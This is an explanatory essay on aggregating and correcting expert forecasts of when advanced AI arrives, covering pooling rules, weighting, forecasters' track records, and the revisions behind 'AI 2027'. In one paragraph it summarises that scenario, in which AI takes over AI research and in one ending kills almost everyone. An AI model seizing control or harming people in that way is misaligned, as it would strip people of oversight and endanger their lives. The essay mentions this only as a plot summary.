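Of Adamczewski's technical changes, the median has the largest numerical effect, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, and he considers the linear pool reasonable too. He has high confidence in the exact curves, which change almost nothing, and moderate confidence in merging the questions. The dates 2031 and 2048 for a 20% chance both rest on answers from the same survey, and the 17-year difference between them comes from these choices.

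Of the changes, he is most confident in showing the range of individual forecasts. The middle half of respondents' curves range from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The much narrower band in earlier charts showed only how precise the average was.

He could not use the geometric mean of odds directly, because for almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer treats them as exactly 0% or 100%. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined odds zero, however many people disagree, unless someone else gives 100%, in which case the result is undefined. When he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the linear pool. He thinks that cap is too severe, since half the survey's respondents were asked for 10% and 90% dates.

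### When averaging probabilities is right

The linear pool gives the right answer if one forecaster has the correct model and nobody can tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for this reason. If three forecasters are equally likely to have the correct model, the chance of the event is the plain average of their three probabilities. A plan's expected value under the pooled forecast also equals the average of its expected values under the individual forecasts.

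The linear pool goes wrong when the forecasters have separate evidence. The essay's example starts with an event at even odds. Two experts find independent evidence against it, and each lowers the probability to 25%. Each piece of evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together they favour it by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 25%. If the event had started at 10%, the same two answers of 25% would mean that each expert had found evidence in its favour, and the right answer would be 50%. In general, if *o₀* is the starting odds and *oᵢ* are the experts' odds,

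combined odds = *o₀* · Π (*oᵢ* / *o₀*).

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events with a stated 25% chance happen 25% of the time. In the first version of the example, both experts may be calibrated even though events to which both give 25% happen only 10% of the time. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) review the theory for disease forecasters in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. A linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide to be calibrated unless the forecasts are identical.

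That extra width can help if the individual forecasts are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use this to explain why the linear pool often works well. Analysts with a long record of outcomes can correct the width directly. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes several methods that adjust the pooled curve with a function analysts can tune on past results, though they cannot yet do this for HLMI forecasts.

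### Extreme answers and extremising

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the case for geometric averaging with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another under the second, and neither sees it. Together they have nearly proved that it is under the third, but the linear pool gives that bed only a 49.98% chance. A geometric average gives much more weight to each person's near-zero probability, so it puts most of the probability on the third bed.

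One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same evidence accumulate and stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. In these simulations, averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. Other replies cite Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the geometric mean of odds and the median have usually outscored the mean on yes-or-no questions. That evidence is useful, but it covers only questions that have already resolved. Respondents who spend a few minutes on a question about the end of the century may have much less reason to give an extreme answer.

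Extreme answers are a concern in the AI surveys. In the comments on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), a reader doubted the expertise of the quarter of respondents who seemed certain of full automation by 2103, and Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. Some of that certainty comes from the fitted curves, since AI Impacts didn't ask anyone about 2103. But Adamczewski notes that many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves.

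The numbers alone can't show whether to trust an extreme answer. Suppose nine people give an event a chance of one in 100 million and a tenth gives it one in ten. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth is wrong and the linear pool's answer of about 1% is far too high. Now suppose the event is catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. The nine worked out how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, but the tenth looked it up and found it in a common virus, so the tenth is right. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the forecasts can get both right.

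For a timeline, the geometric mean of odds can also depend heavily on the curve fitted to an expert's answers, even in years the expert didn't forecast. In the example with experts A and B, A gives a 50% chance by 2029, but B gave no forecast for any year before 2033. If B's fitted curve puts the chance by 2029 at 1%, the combined chance is about 9%. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the combined chance is about 3%. The linear pool is about 25% in both cases.

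Geometric averaging can also be inconsistent. The essay describes three experts who divide their probability among three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. An analyst can rescale the results to 33.3% each, but then the combined probability of an outcome depends on whether the survey also asked about the others. If the outcomes are three successive periods and the analyst combines cumulative probabilities instead, the total is 100%, but the middle period gets 35% and the others 32.5% each, even though nothing in the forecasts favours the middle period.

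Some analysts then *extremise* the combined odds by raising them to a power *d* greater than 1. With the two experts at 25%, the geometric mean of the odds is 1/3, and squaring it gives odds of 1/9, which is the correct 10%. The right power is *n* if *n* experts start from even odds and have completely independent evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence. Forecasters on AI panels often rely on the same few reports and measurements, so the right power for them is probably much closer to 1 than to the number of panellists.

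Extremising also needs a sensible starting probability, and 50% is an arbitrary choice for a question such as arrival by 2036. If an analyst uses 50% for every year of a timeline, the median year stays the same, but the chances of very early and very late arrival both shrink. A planner worried about early arrival would see a lower probability of it, even if no panellist had given any reason to rule it out.

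### Middle values and average dates

Analysts who distrust extreme answers but can't tell which ones are wrong can trim them. Howerton and colleagues describe a method that drops the highest and lowest probabilities for each year and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case of trimming, since it drops everything except the middle. It suits a panel with a few careless members, but on a divided panel it can hide a large minority. If 45 of 100 panellists give a 90% chance of arrival by 2036 and the other 55 give 1%, the median is 1% and the mean is 41%. A planner who saw only the median would not know that nearly half the panellists think arrival by 2036 is very likely.

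Quantile averaging treats the differences between forecasts as noise around one underlying distribution and averages them out, while the linear pool treats each forecast as describing a future that could really happen and preserves the differences. Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped forecasts of disease cases, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging gives a single bell-shaped distribution centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean but keeps both peaks, and its standard deviation is about 12.7.

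*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites evidence that quantile averaging does better than the linear pool and geometric averaging when the individual forecasts have large biases. That makes sense if some forecasts are too early and others too late. But *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that if each forecast is too narrow, the quantile average can be too narrow as well. It proposes a compromise, averaging the curves along sloping lines between the vertical and the horizontal. Someone still has to choose the slope, and for AI timelines there are no outcomes to guide the choice.

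Quantile averaging could suit the two question wordings in AI Impacts' survey, since the difference between their results comes from the wording. Averaging their waits for an even chance of HLMI, 17 and 34 years, gives 25.5 years, while the linear pool gave 24, so the choice of rule makes little difference there. Quantile averaging suits A and B much less well if A expects automated research to speed up AI progress and B does not, because averaging their dates then produces a compromise that neither believes. It also can't produce a 90% year if a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, because that person has no 90% year to average.

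For most disagreements about AI timelines, the linear pool is the safest starting point. It keeps both fast and slow futures, can include a probability that the event never happens, and limits how far one careless answer can move the result. Its main drawback is that the combined distribution is too wide if the experts are already calibrated. An analyst can also calculate the median, and a large gap between the two results is a reason to show planners the individual forecasts.

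### Weights

All these rules need weights. Equal weights do well in many fields, according to Howerton and colleagues, but they let an analyst change the result by deciding what counts as a separate forecast. Weights based on past accuracy need a record of relevant forecasts. Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI timelines instead based its weights on judgement, averaging eight staff members' ratings of how much they trusted each of ten forecasts.

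The review handled five explicit models separately from five forecasts based on people's overall judgement. It combined the models with a linear pool, reasoning that each starts from different assumptions:

P(arrival) = Σ P(assumptions of model *m*) · P(arrival given those assumptions).

For the judgement-based forecasts it used the geometric mean of odds, because those forecasters had already tried to take everything into account. The results were far apart:

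| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | Median | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The review's dates are outdated because most forecasts have since moved earlier, but it still shows how weights can affect a combined forecast. Epoch AI warned that its combined dates depended on the weights and even more on the rule used to combine the forecasts. The rule does matter when it averages years, because one model's median was later than the year 3000. But the two rules that Epoch AI used give similar probabilities for 2050. Applied to the review's rounded figures, the geometric mean of odds gives about 24% instead of 27% for the models, and the linear pool leaves the judgement-based forecasts at 57%. Most of the 44-year gap between the medians therefore comes from the forecasts themselves.

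The models' combined result depends heavily on whose weights are used. The staff gave the most weight, 0.50 on average, to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. Individual staff members' weights for it ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. It gave a 47% chance of arrival by 2050, while the next most trusted model, which relies mainly on how long AI research has gone on without success, gave 11%. The five models together give about 16% by 2050 with one staff member's weights and about 41% with another's. The judgement-based forecasts for 2050 ranged only from 40% to 63%, so no set of weights could have moved their linear pool outside that range.

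The formula for combining the models is exact only if just one of the five sets of assumptions is true. All five could be wrong, or more than one could be true. For example, one model estimated when a whole human brain could be simulated, which could become possible whether or not another route to advanced AI succeeds. Cotra's work also appears in both groups, once as the biological anchors model and once as the personal forecast she derived from it. Staff who trusted the model tended to give her personal forecast more weight too. A planner who averaged the two groups' results would therefore count much of the same reasoning twice.

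## How past forecasts erred and whether to correct for it

Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but it keeps any error they share. If a panel has repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, a planner might shift the panel's combined forecast towards earlier dates. This improves the forecast only if the past errors were consistent and are likely to recur in forecasts of the planner's own milestone.

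### Testing a record

An analyst can test numerical forecasts by finding the quantile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If a forecaster gave an 80% chance that the best model would score at most 60 points on a test, and it scored 60, the outcome fell at the 80% quantile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly across the quantiles, with a tenth below the 10% quantile and half below the median. Outcomes that bunch at both ends mean that the forecasts were too narrow. In capability forecasts, bunching at the high end means that the forecaster expected too little progress.

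The same results can supply a correction. Let *F(t)* be the forecast chance of arrival by year *t*, and let *G(u)* be the share of past arrivals that came at or before the forecaster's quantile *u*. The corrected curve is

*F\*(t)* = *G*(*F(t)*).

Suppose that half of a panel's past capability outcomes fell above its 80% quantile. In terms of dates, half of the arrivals came before the 20% quantile, so *G*(20%) = 50%. The hypothetical forecaster whose median was 2041 gave a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2033. The correction makes 2033 the new median, and a planner needs strong evidence before moving a date by eight years.

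### Forecasts that have resolved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and related developments. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. On four of them, AI reached results that the participants had thought unlikely:

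| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

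Both the superforecasters and the experts clearly expected too little progress. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts. This calculation treats the four questions as independent, which they were not, since better language models contributed to all four results.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, and a correction based on all 38 questions would have hidden their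 error about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel made similar errors. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, while the new model solved five. AI therefore reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, but the new model had solved only four more problems than any of them had.

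Panellists also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. LEAP (2025), the panel's report on an earlier wave, covers 277 experts who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% in the first year. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

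In Todd's scoring of the 18 months up to October 2026, AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still expected too little. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Some of the comparisons are:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
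| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Published AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's early forecasts contained errors that Todd attributes to two mistakes. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, but Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd read test scores on the wrong scale. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved.

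### Weaknesses in the record

Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived can make a calibrated forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a median arrival date of 2041. If those forecasts are calibrated, about ten milestones will have arrived by the end of 2031, all of them before the median date. An analyst who scores only those ten will conclude that the forecaster's dates were far too late, because the analysis leaves out the other 90, some of which will arrive after 2041.

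Counting only resolved questions can exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Olympiad and Millennium Prize questions both have this problem because they ask when something will happen. Forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already beaten by October have it too, since nobody could yet tell which of the other forecasts were too high. Questions about a level on a fixed past date, such as the MATH and MMLU scores, do not have this problem. An analyst can avoid it by fixing the list of questions in advance and counting the unresolved ones too.

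The record is even weaker evidence because many of the misses since 2024 depended on the same question, whether the faster trend would last. If ten independent forecasts each have an even chance of being too slow, all ten will be too slow about once in 1,000 times. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the ten count as fewer than two independent forecasts, and two independent forecasts will both be too slow a quarter of the time.

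Forecasters who expected rapid progress did not always underestimate it. Epoch AI scored the 2025 forecasts from the survey of 421 mostly junior forecasters. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the best model scored 1.13. They were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% against 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, which tests hacking (62% against 82%). They also expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. A correction fitted to a panel of superforecasters would therefore have made this group's benchmark forecasts worse.

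Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the milestone that a plan depends on. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because one thinks high scores mean that AI can nearly do the job and the other doesn't. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Those forecasts are more relevant to an agency planning its staffing than forecasts of mathematics scores.

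Older predictions of advanced AI erred in the other direction, expecting it too early. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 timelines in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates or from predictions that had already failed. More recently, four of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gave dates that were too early, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are probably bolder than a typical expert's view. Even so, its list and the tournament show opposite errors, so a planner needs the track record of similar forecasters on similar questions.

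### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it changed its dates. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, took its year from the most likely date rather than the median. The table shows how Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates have changed for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any intellectual work. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates were calculated from the shift of about 18 months that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports.

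| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two versions of their model pointed to 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding; Lifland allowed for errors in the model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo: a conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
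| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | New models could complete longer coding tasks than expected |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research |

In April 2026 the two forecasters lowered their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length needed to automate coding from three years of human work to one, because he found a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, so impressive.

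Their August update moved the dates slightly earlier and added two new methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues explain that some of them had been assuming nobody would deliberately slow AI development, while their published notes implied the opposite. Since August, their dates have all assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they are not exactly comparable with earlier ones.

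That update shows how a correction for past errors can go wrong. Lifland's earlier model had predicted superhuman coding in December 2028, and Lifland had moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By August 2026 the later date looked more accurate. Lifland therefore moved the new model's dates later too, though by less, and a colleague cut its chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Less than three months later, METR's estimate pointed to faster progress than the model had predicted. It is reasonable to allow for unknown mistakes, but they may not be in the same direction as the last one.

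Suppose an agency needs three years to build safeguards and wants to finish by Kokotajlo's median. Reading "2028" as the middle of that year, it starts work in mid-2025. In August the median moves to the end of 2029, so the agency stops and plans to restart at the end of 2026. Two more revisions push the planned restart to December 2027. In April 2026 the median moves up to mid-2029, and the agency restarts that summer. It finishes in mid-2029, about a year later than if it had ignored every revision.

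An agency that followed Lifland's forecasts would not have started. Its start date would have moved from mid-2028 to early 2032 and then back to mid-2030. The November forecast, which centres on around the start of 2028, would then have implied a start in early 2025.

Both agencies are wrong to treat each median as the date of arrival. Kokotajlo's median moved later by nearly three years during 2025. In August 2026, his 80% interval for automated coding was wider than that shift, running from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters had always allowed for the dates they later moved to. An agency could have asked whether the chance of early arrival was still high enough to justify the safeguards, and for many projects the answer would have stayed the same all year.

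Planners should also be wary of assuming that forecasts will keep moving in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Todd did, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. A planner who added a few years at the end of 2025 because dates had been moving later would have adjusted in the opposite direction from the forecasters' next revisions.

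A consistent forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as arrival by 2036, already equals the average of what that forecaster expects to believe later:

*P*(now) = E[*P*(later)].

If a planner can reliably predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision, the forecaster has left out some evidence. This rule does not apply to median dates, which move later whenever time passes without the milestone arriving. In the invented timeline, if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2031 and nothing else has changed, the median moves from 2041 to 2043, even without any new evidence of slower AI progress.

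### Weighting by past accuracy

An analyst can give more weight to the forecasters who have done best instead of shifting the whole curve. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a widely used way to do this. Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. The quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest.

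Let *pᵢ* be those expected shares and *sᵢ* the shares the analyst finds over *N* questions. The analyst calculates

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* · ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

and then the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* · *I*. This probability is the expert's calibration score. The analyst multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's forecasts are, drops experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and uses the results as weights in a linear pool.

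In an invented example, two experts give equally narrow forecasts on ten seed questions. For expert A, the numbers of true answers in the four ranges are 1, 4, 5 and 0, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. For expert B, they are 0, 3, 4 and 3, with the last three answers above the 95% quantile, and the score is about 0.06. A therefore gets roughly 11 times B's weight. But if one unexpected advance caused all three of B's misses, B's low score results from counting one mistake three times.

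The choice of seed questions could also change the combined date. Over all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so they would get similar weights. On the four AI questions, the experts did better. The tournament's median dates for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Scoring people only on the AI questions would give the experts more weight and move the combined date towards 2046.

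Nobody has yet shown that accuracy on near-term questions carries over to long-range AI forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions about the near future, and Hadshar finds little evidence that their advantage extends to AI or to long horizons. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate participants would not have favoured higher or lower estimates. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts relative to superforecasters on AGI.

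A simpler way to use the record is to add a trend forecast to the ensemble. Individual tournament participants did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined median did not clearly beat it. The questions favored the rule, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But several of the 421 forecasters who underestimated Cybench had ignored its existing trend, and with a trend forecast in the ensemble they would at least have had to explain why they expected a slowdown.

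### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a target and planned their research around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can similarly attract money and researchers. They can also lead governments to restrict development, which would delay the predicted progress.

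Forecasts can influence the events they predict, which makes a track record harder to interpret. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a slower pace of development. If governments agreed and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown, and an analyst would have to leave it out of the record. An agency that moves its own planning date will probably have little effect on AI progress, but a large government that announces an earlier date, or a company that orders chips because of one, could help speed it up.

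### How far to move the curve

The evidence is strong enough to correct some forecasts. If a panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's predicts next year's test scores, a planner should expect the results to fall above its median more often than below. Such panels' forecasts have been too low several times, including after the Institute published the tournament results in September 2025. Before making a correction, a planner should check when the forecasts were made and whether the panellists have already allowed for their earlier misses, as Todd has. Otherwise the correction may count the same evidence twice.

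For a distant milestone such as HLMI, the planner has to judge how likely it is that the short-term error carries over. If that probability is *λ*, the curve becomes

*λ* · *F\*(t)* + (1 − *λ*) · *F(t)*.

Take the invented timeline again, with half of past arrivals spread evenly over the earliest 20% of the forecast and the rest spread evenly over the remainder. These are the results for three values of *λ*:

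| *λ* | Chance by the end of 2031 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 10% | 35% | End of 2041 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 41% | Early 2040 |
| 1 (full correction) | 25% | 59% | End of 2033 |

A value of 0.25 seems reasonable for a milestone that differs greatly from the questions that have resolved, but this is a judgement that no record can yet confirm. It moves the median by less than two years but raises the chance of arrival by 2031 by two-fifths. A planner may also want to prepare for early arrival because preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. That consideration belongs in the comparison of plans, because building it into the probabilities as well would count it twice.

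## Reporting a distribution as a date or a range

Most people who act on a combined and corrected forecast will see only a sentence about it, often with a single year. That year can leave out a lot. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that his forecast had since moved earlier.

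### Mode, median and mean

Kokotajlo's curve is *right-skewed*, meaning it rises quickly to its peak and then falls slowly, in this case over several decades. Timelines usually have this shape because AI can't arrive earlier than now but could take a very long time. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, adds in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that a hardware breakthrough can speed AI up, but a war or strict regulation can delay it by much more. When Harms wrote in April 2025, AGI forecasts on the public sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

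The *lognormal* curve, a common model for waiting times, shows how the three usual averages separate. If the median wait is *m* years and the logarithm of the wait has standard deviation σ, then

mode = *m* · e^(−σ²), median = *m*, mean = *m* · e^(σ²/2).

The mode, median and mean are equal when σ is zero. As σ grows, the mode moves earlier and the mean moves later. Counting from January 2026, a median wait of five years and a σ of 0.83 put the mode in mid-2028, the median at the end of 2030 and the mean in early 2033. This curve matches most of Kokotajlo's figures, including the 27% chance by the end of 2028. But it reaches 90% in 2040, sooner than his forecast does, so his forecast has a longer tail and any mean would be later still. On this curve, even the most likely year of arrival, 2028, has only about a 13% chance.

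The mode, median and mean are each the best single guess under a different penalty for being wrong. The mode is best if only getting the exact year right counts. The median minimizes the average error in years. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so a few very late possibilities can make it much later.

The mode also depends on how the analyst divides up time. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, which falls in the current American presidential term, but he gave that term 28% and the next one 35%.

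The mean has a worse problem. Any forecast that gives "never" some probability, like the invented timeline earlier, has no mean, because "never" is not a year. Even if a forecaster is certain that AI will arrive, moving a 5% chance from 2100 to 3000 makes the mean 45 years later without changing the median.

Averaging a forecaster's dates without counting "never" can make the forecast look earlier when the forecaster has become more sceptical. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to 2030 and 50% to 2070, so the mean is 2050. The forecaster then comes to doubt the slower route and moves 40 percentage points from 2070 to "never". The mean of the remaining dates falls to about 2037, although the forecaster now thinks AI is less likely to arrive at all. A median that counts "never" as later than any date avoids this problem, provided the chance that AI eventually arrives is at least 50%.

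### How *AI 2027* got its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps its AI under control.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when work on the first draft started in early 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of an argument that Eli Lifland and another forecaster had been developing. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years,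 or close to it, so they kept that year.

The way the team wrote the story also favoured an early date. Harms compares it to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time, which leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. Lifland makes a similar point about surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, a story that always follows the most likely course will never include it. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%.

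Readers had some reason to take the year as a prediction. In the introduction, the team called the scenario their "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. Harms wished the team had warned more visibly that events would probably go more slowly, since the warning was in places such as the first footnote. Harms also expected people to look back on the story as too fast. Lifland says the team included two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too confident. But the story is the same for most of 2027 in both versions, so the second ending did nothing to show that the date was uncertain. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

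The misunderstanding became obvious after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline". The article correctly called 2027 the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had already been longer than that. But it then compared 2027 with 2034, the new model's date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that this compared an old mode with the output of a model run with median settings, and that the settings shown were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's.

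Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half years later. The Independent's description of a delay of about three years was therefore reasonable, but a reader who subtracted the two dates would have got seven years.

In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* had a headline about a man who had warned that the world would end by 2027 and then moved the deadline. The article explained that 2027 was only the most likely date for AI to program autonomously, and that in one version of the story humanity was destroyed in 2030. Both outlets printed the caveat, but neither put it in the headline. An analyst can make the caveat harder to leave out by putting the probability next to the year, as in "a 27% chance by 2028".

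The same confusion can arise when forecasts move earlier. After the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Zvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

### Ord's objection to single dates

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as something like "between three and five years", which here means about March 2029 to March 2031. That window lies entirely within the next presidential term, so Kokotajlo must have given it less than 35%, and its probability under the lognormal curve above is about 22%. A listener who understood the forecast this way would be planning for AI to arrive in a period when Kokotajlo thought it probably wouldn't.

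Ord thinks people also treat a named year as a deadline and feel entitled to complain once it passes without the event. They may then dismiss the forecaster, and others who take AI risk seriously, even if the forecast always allowed for a later date. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027.

Single dates can make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both claims, which are compatible because the first draws attention to a possibility that would matter a great deal and the second compares probabilities. In 2023 Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped considerably.

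Ord imagines a smart policymaker concluding from Kokotajlo's forecast that we have no idea when AI will arrive. In this summary, it could come anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord admits that "no idea" undersells what the forecast contains but still prefers this summary to "four years". However, the summary omits that Kokotajlo put 63% of the probability before January 2033, which a planner would want to know.

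### Two points and the spread among experts

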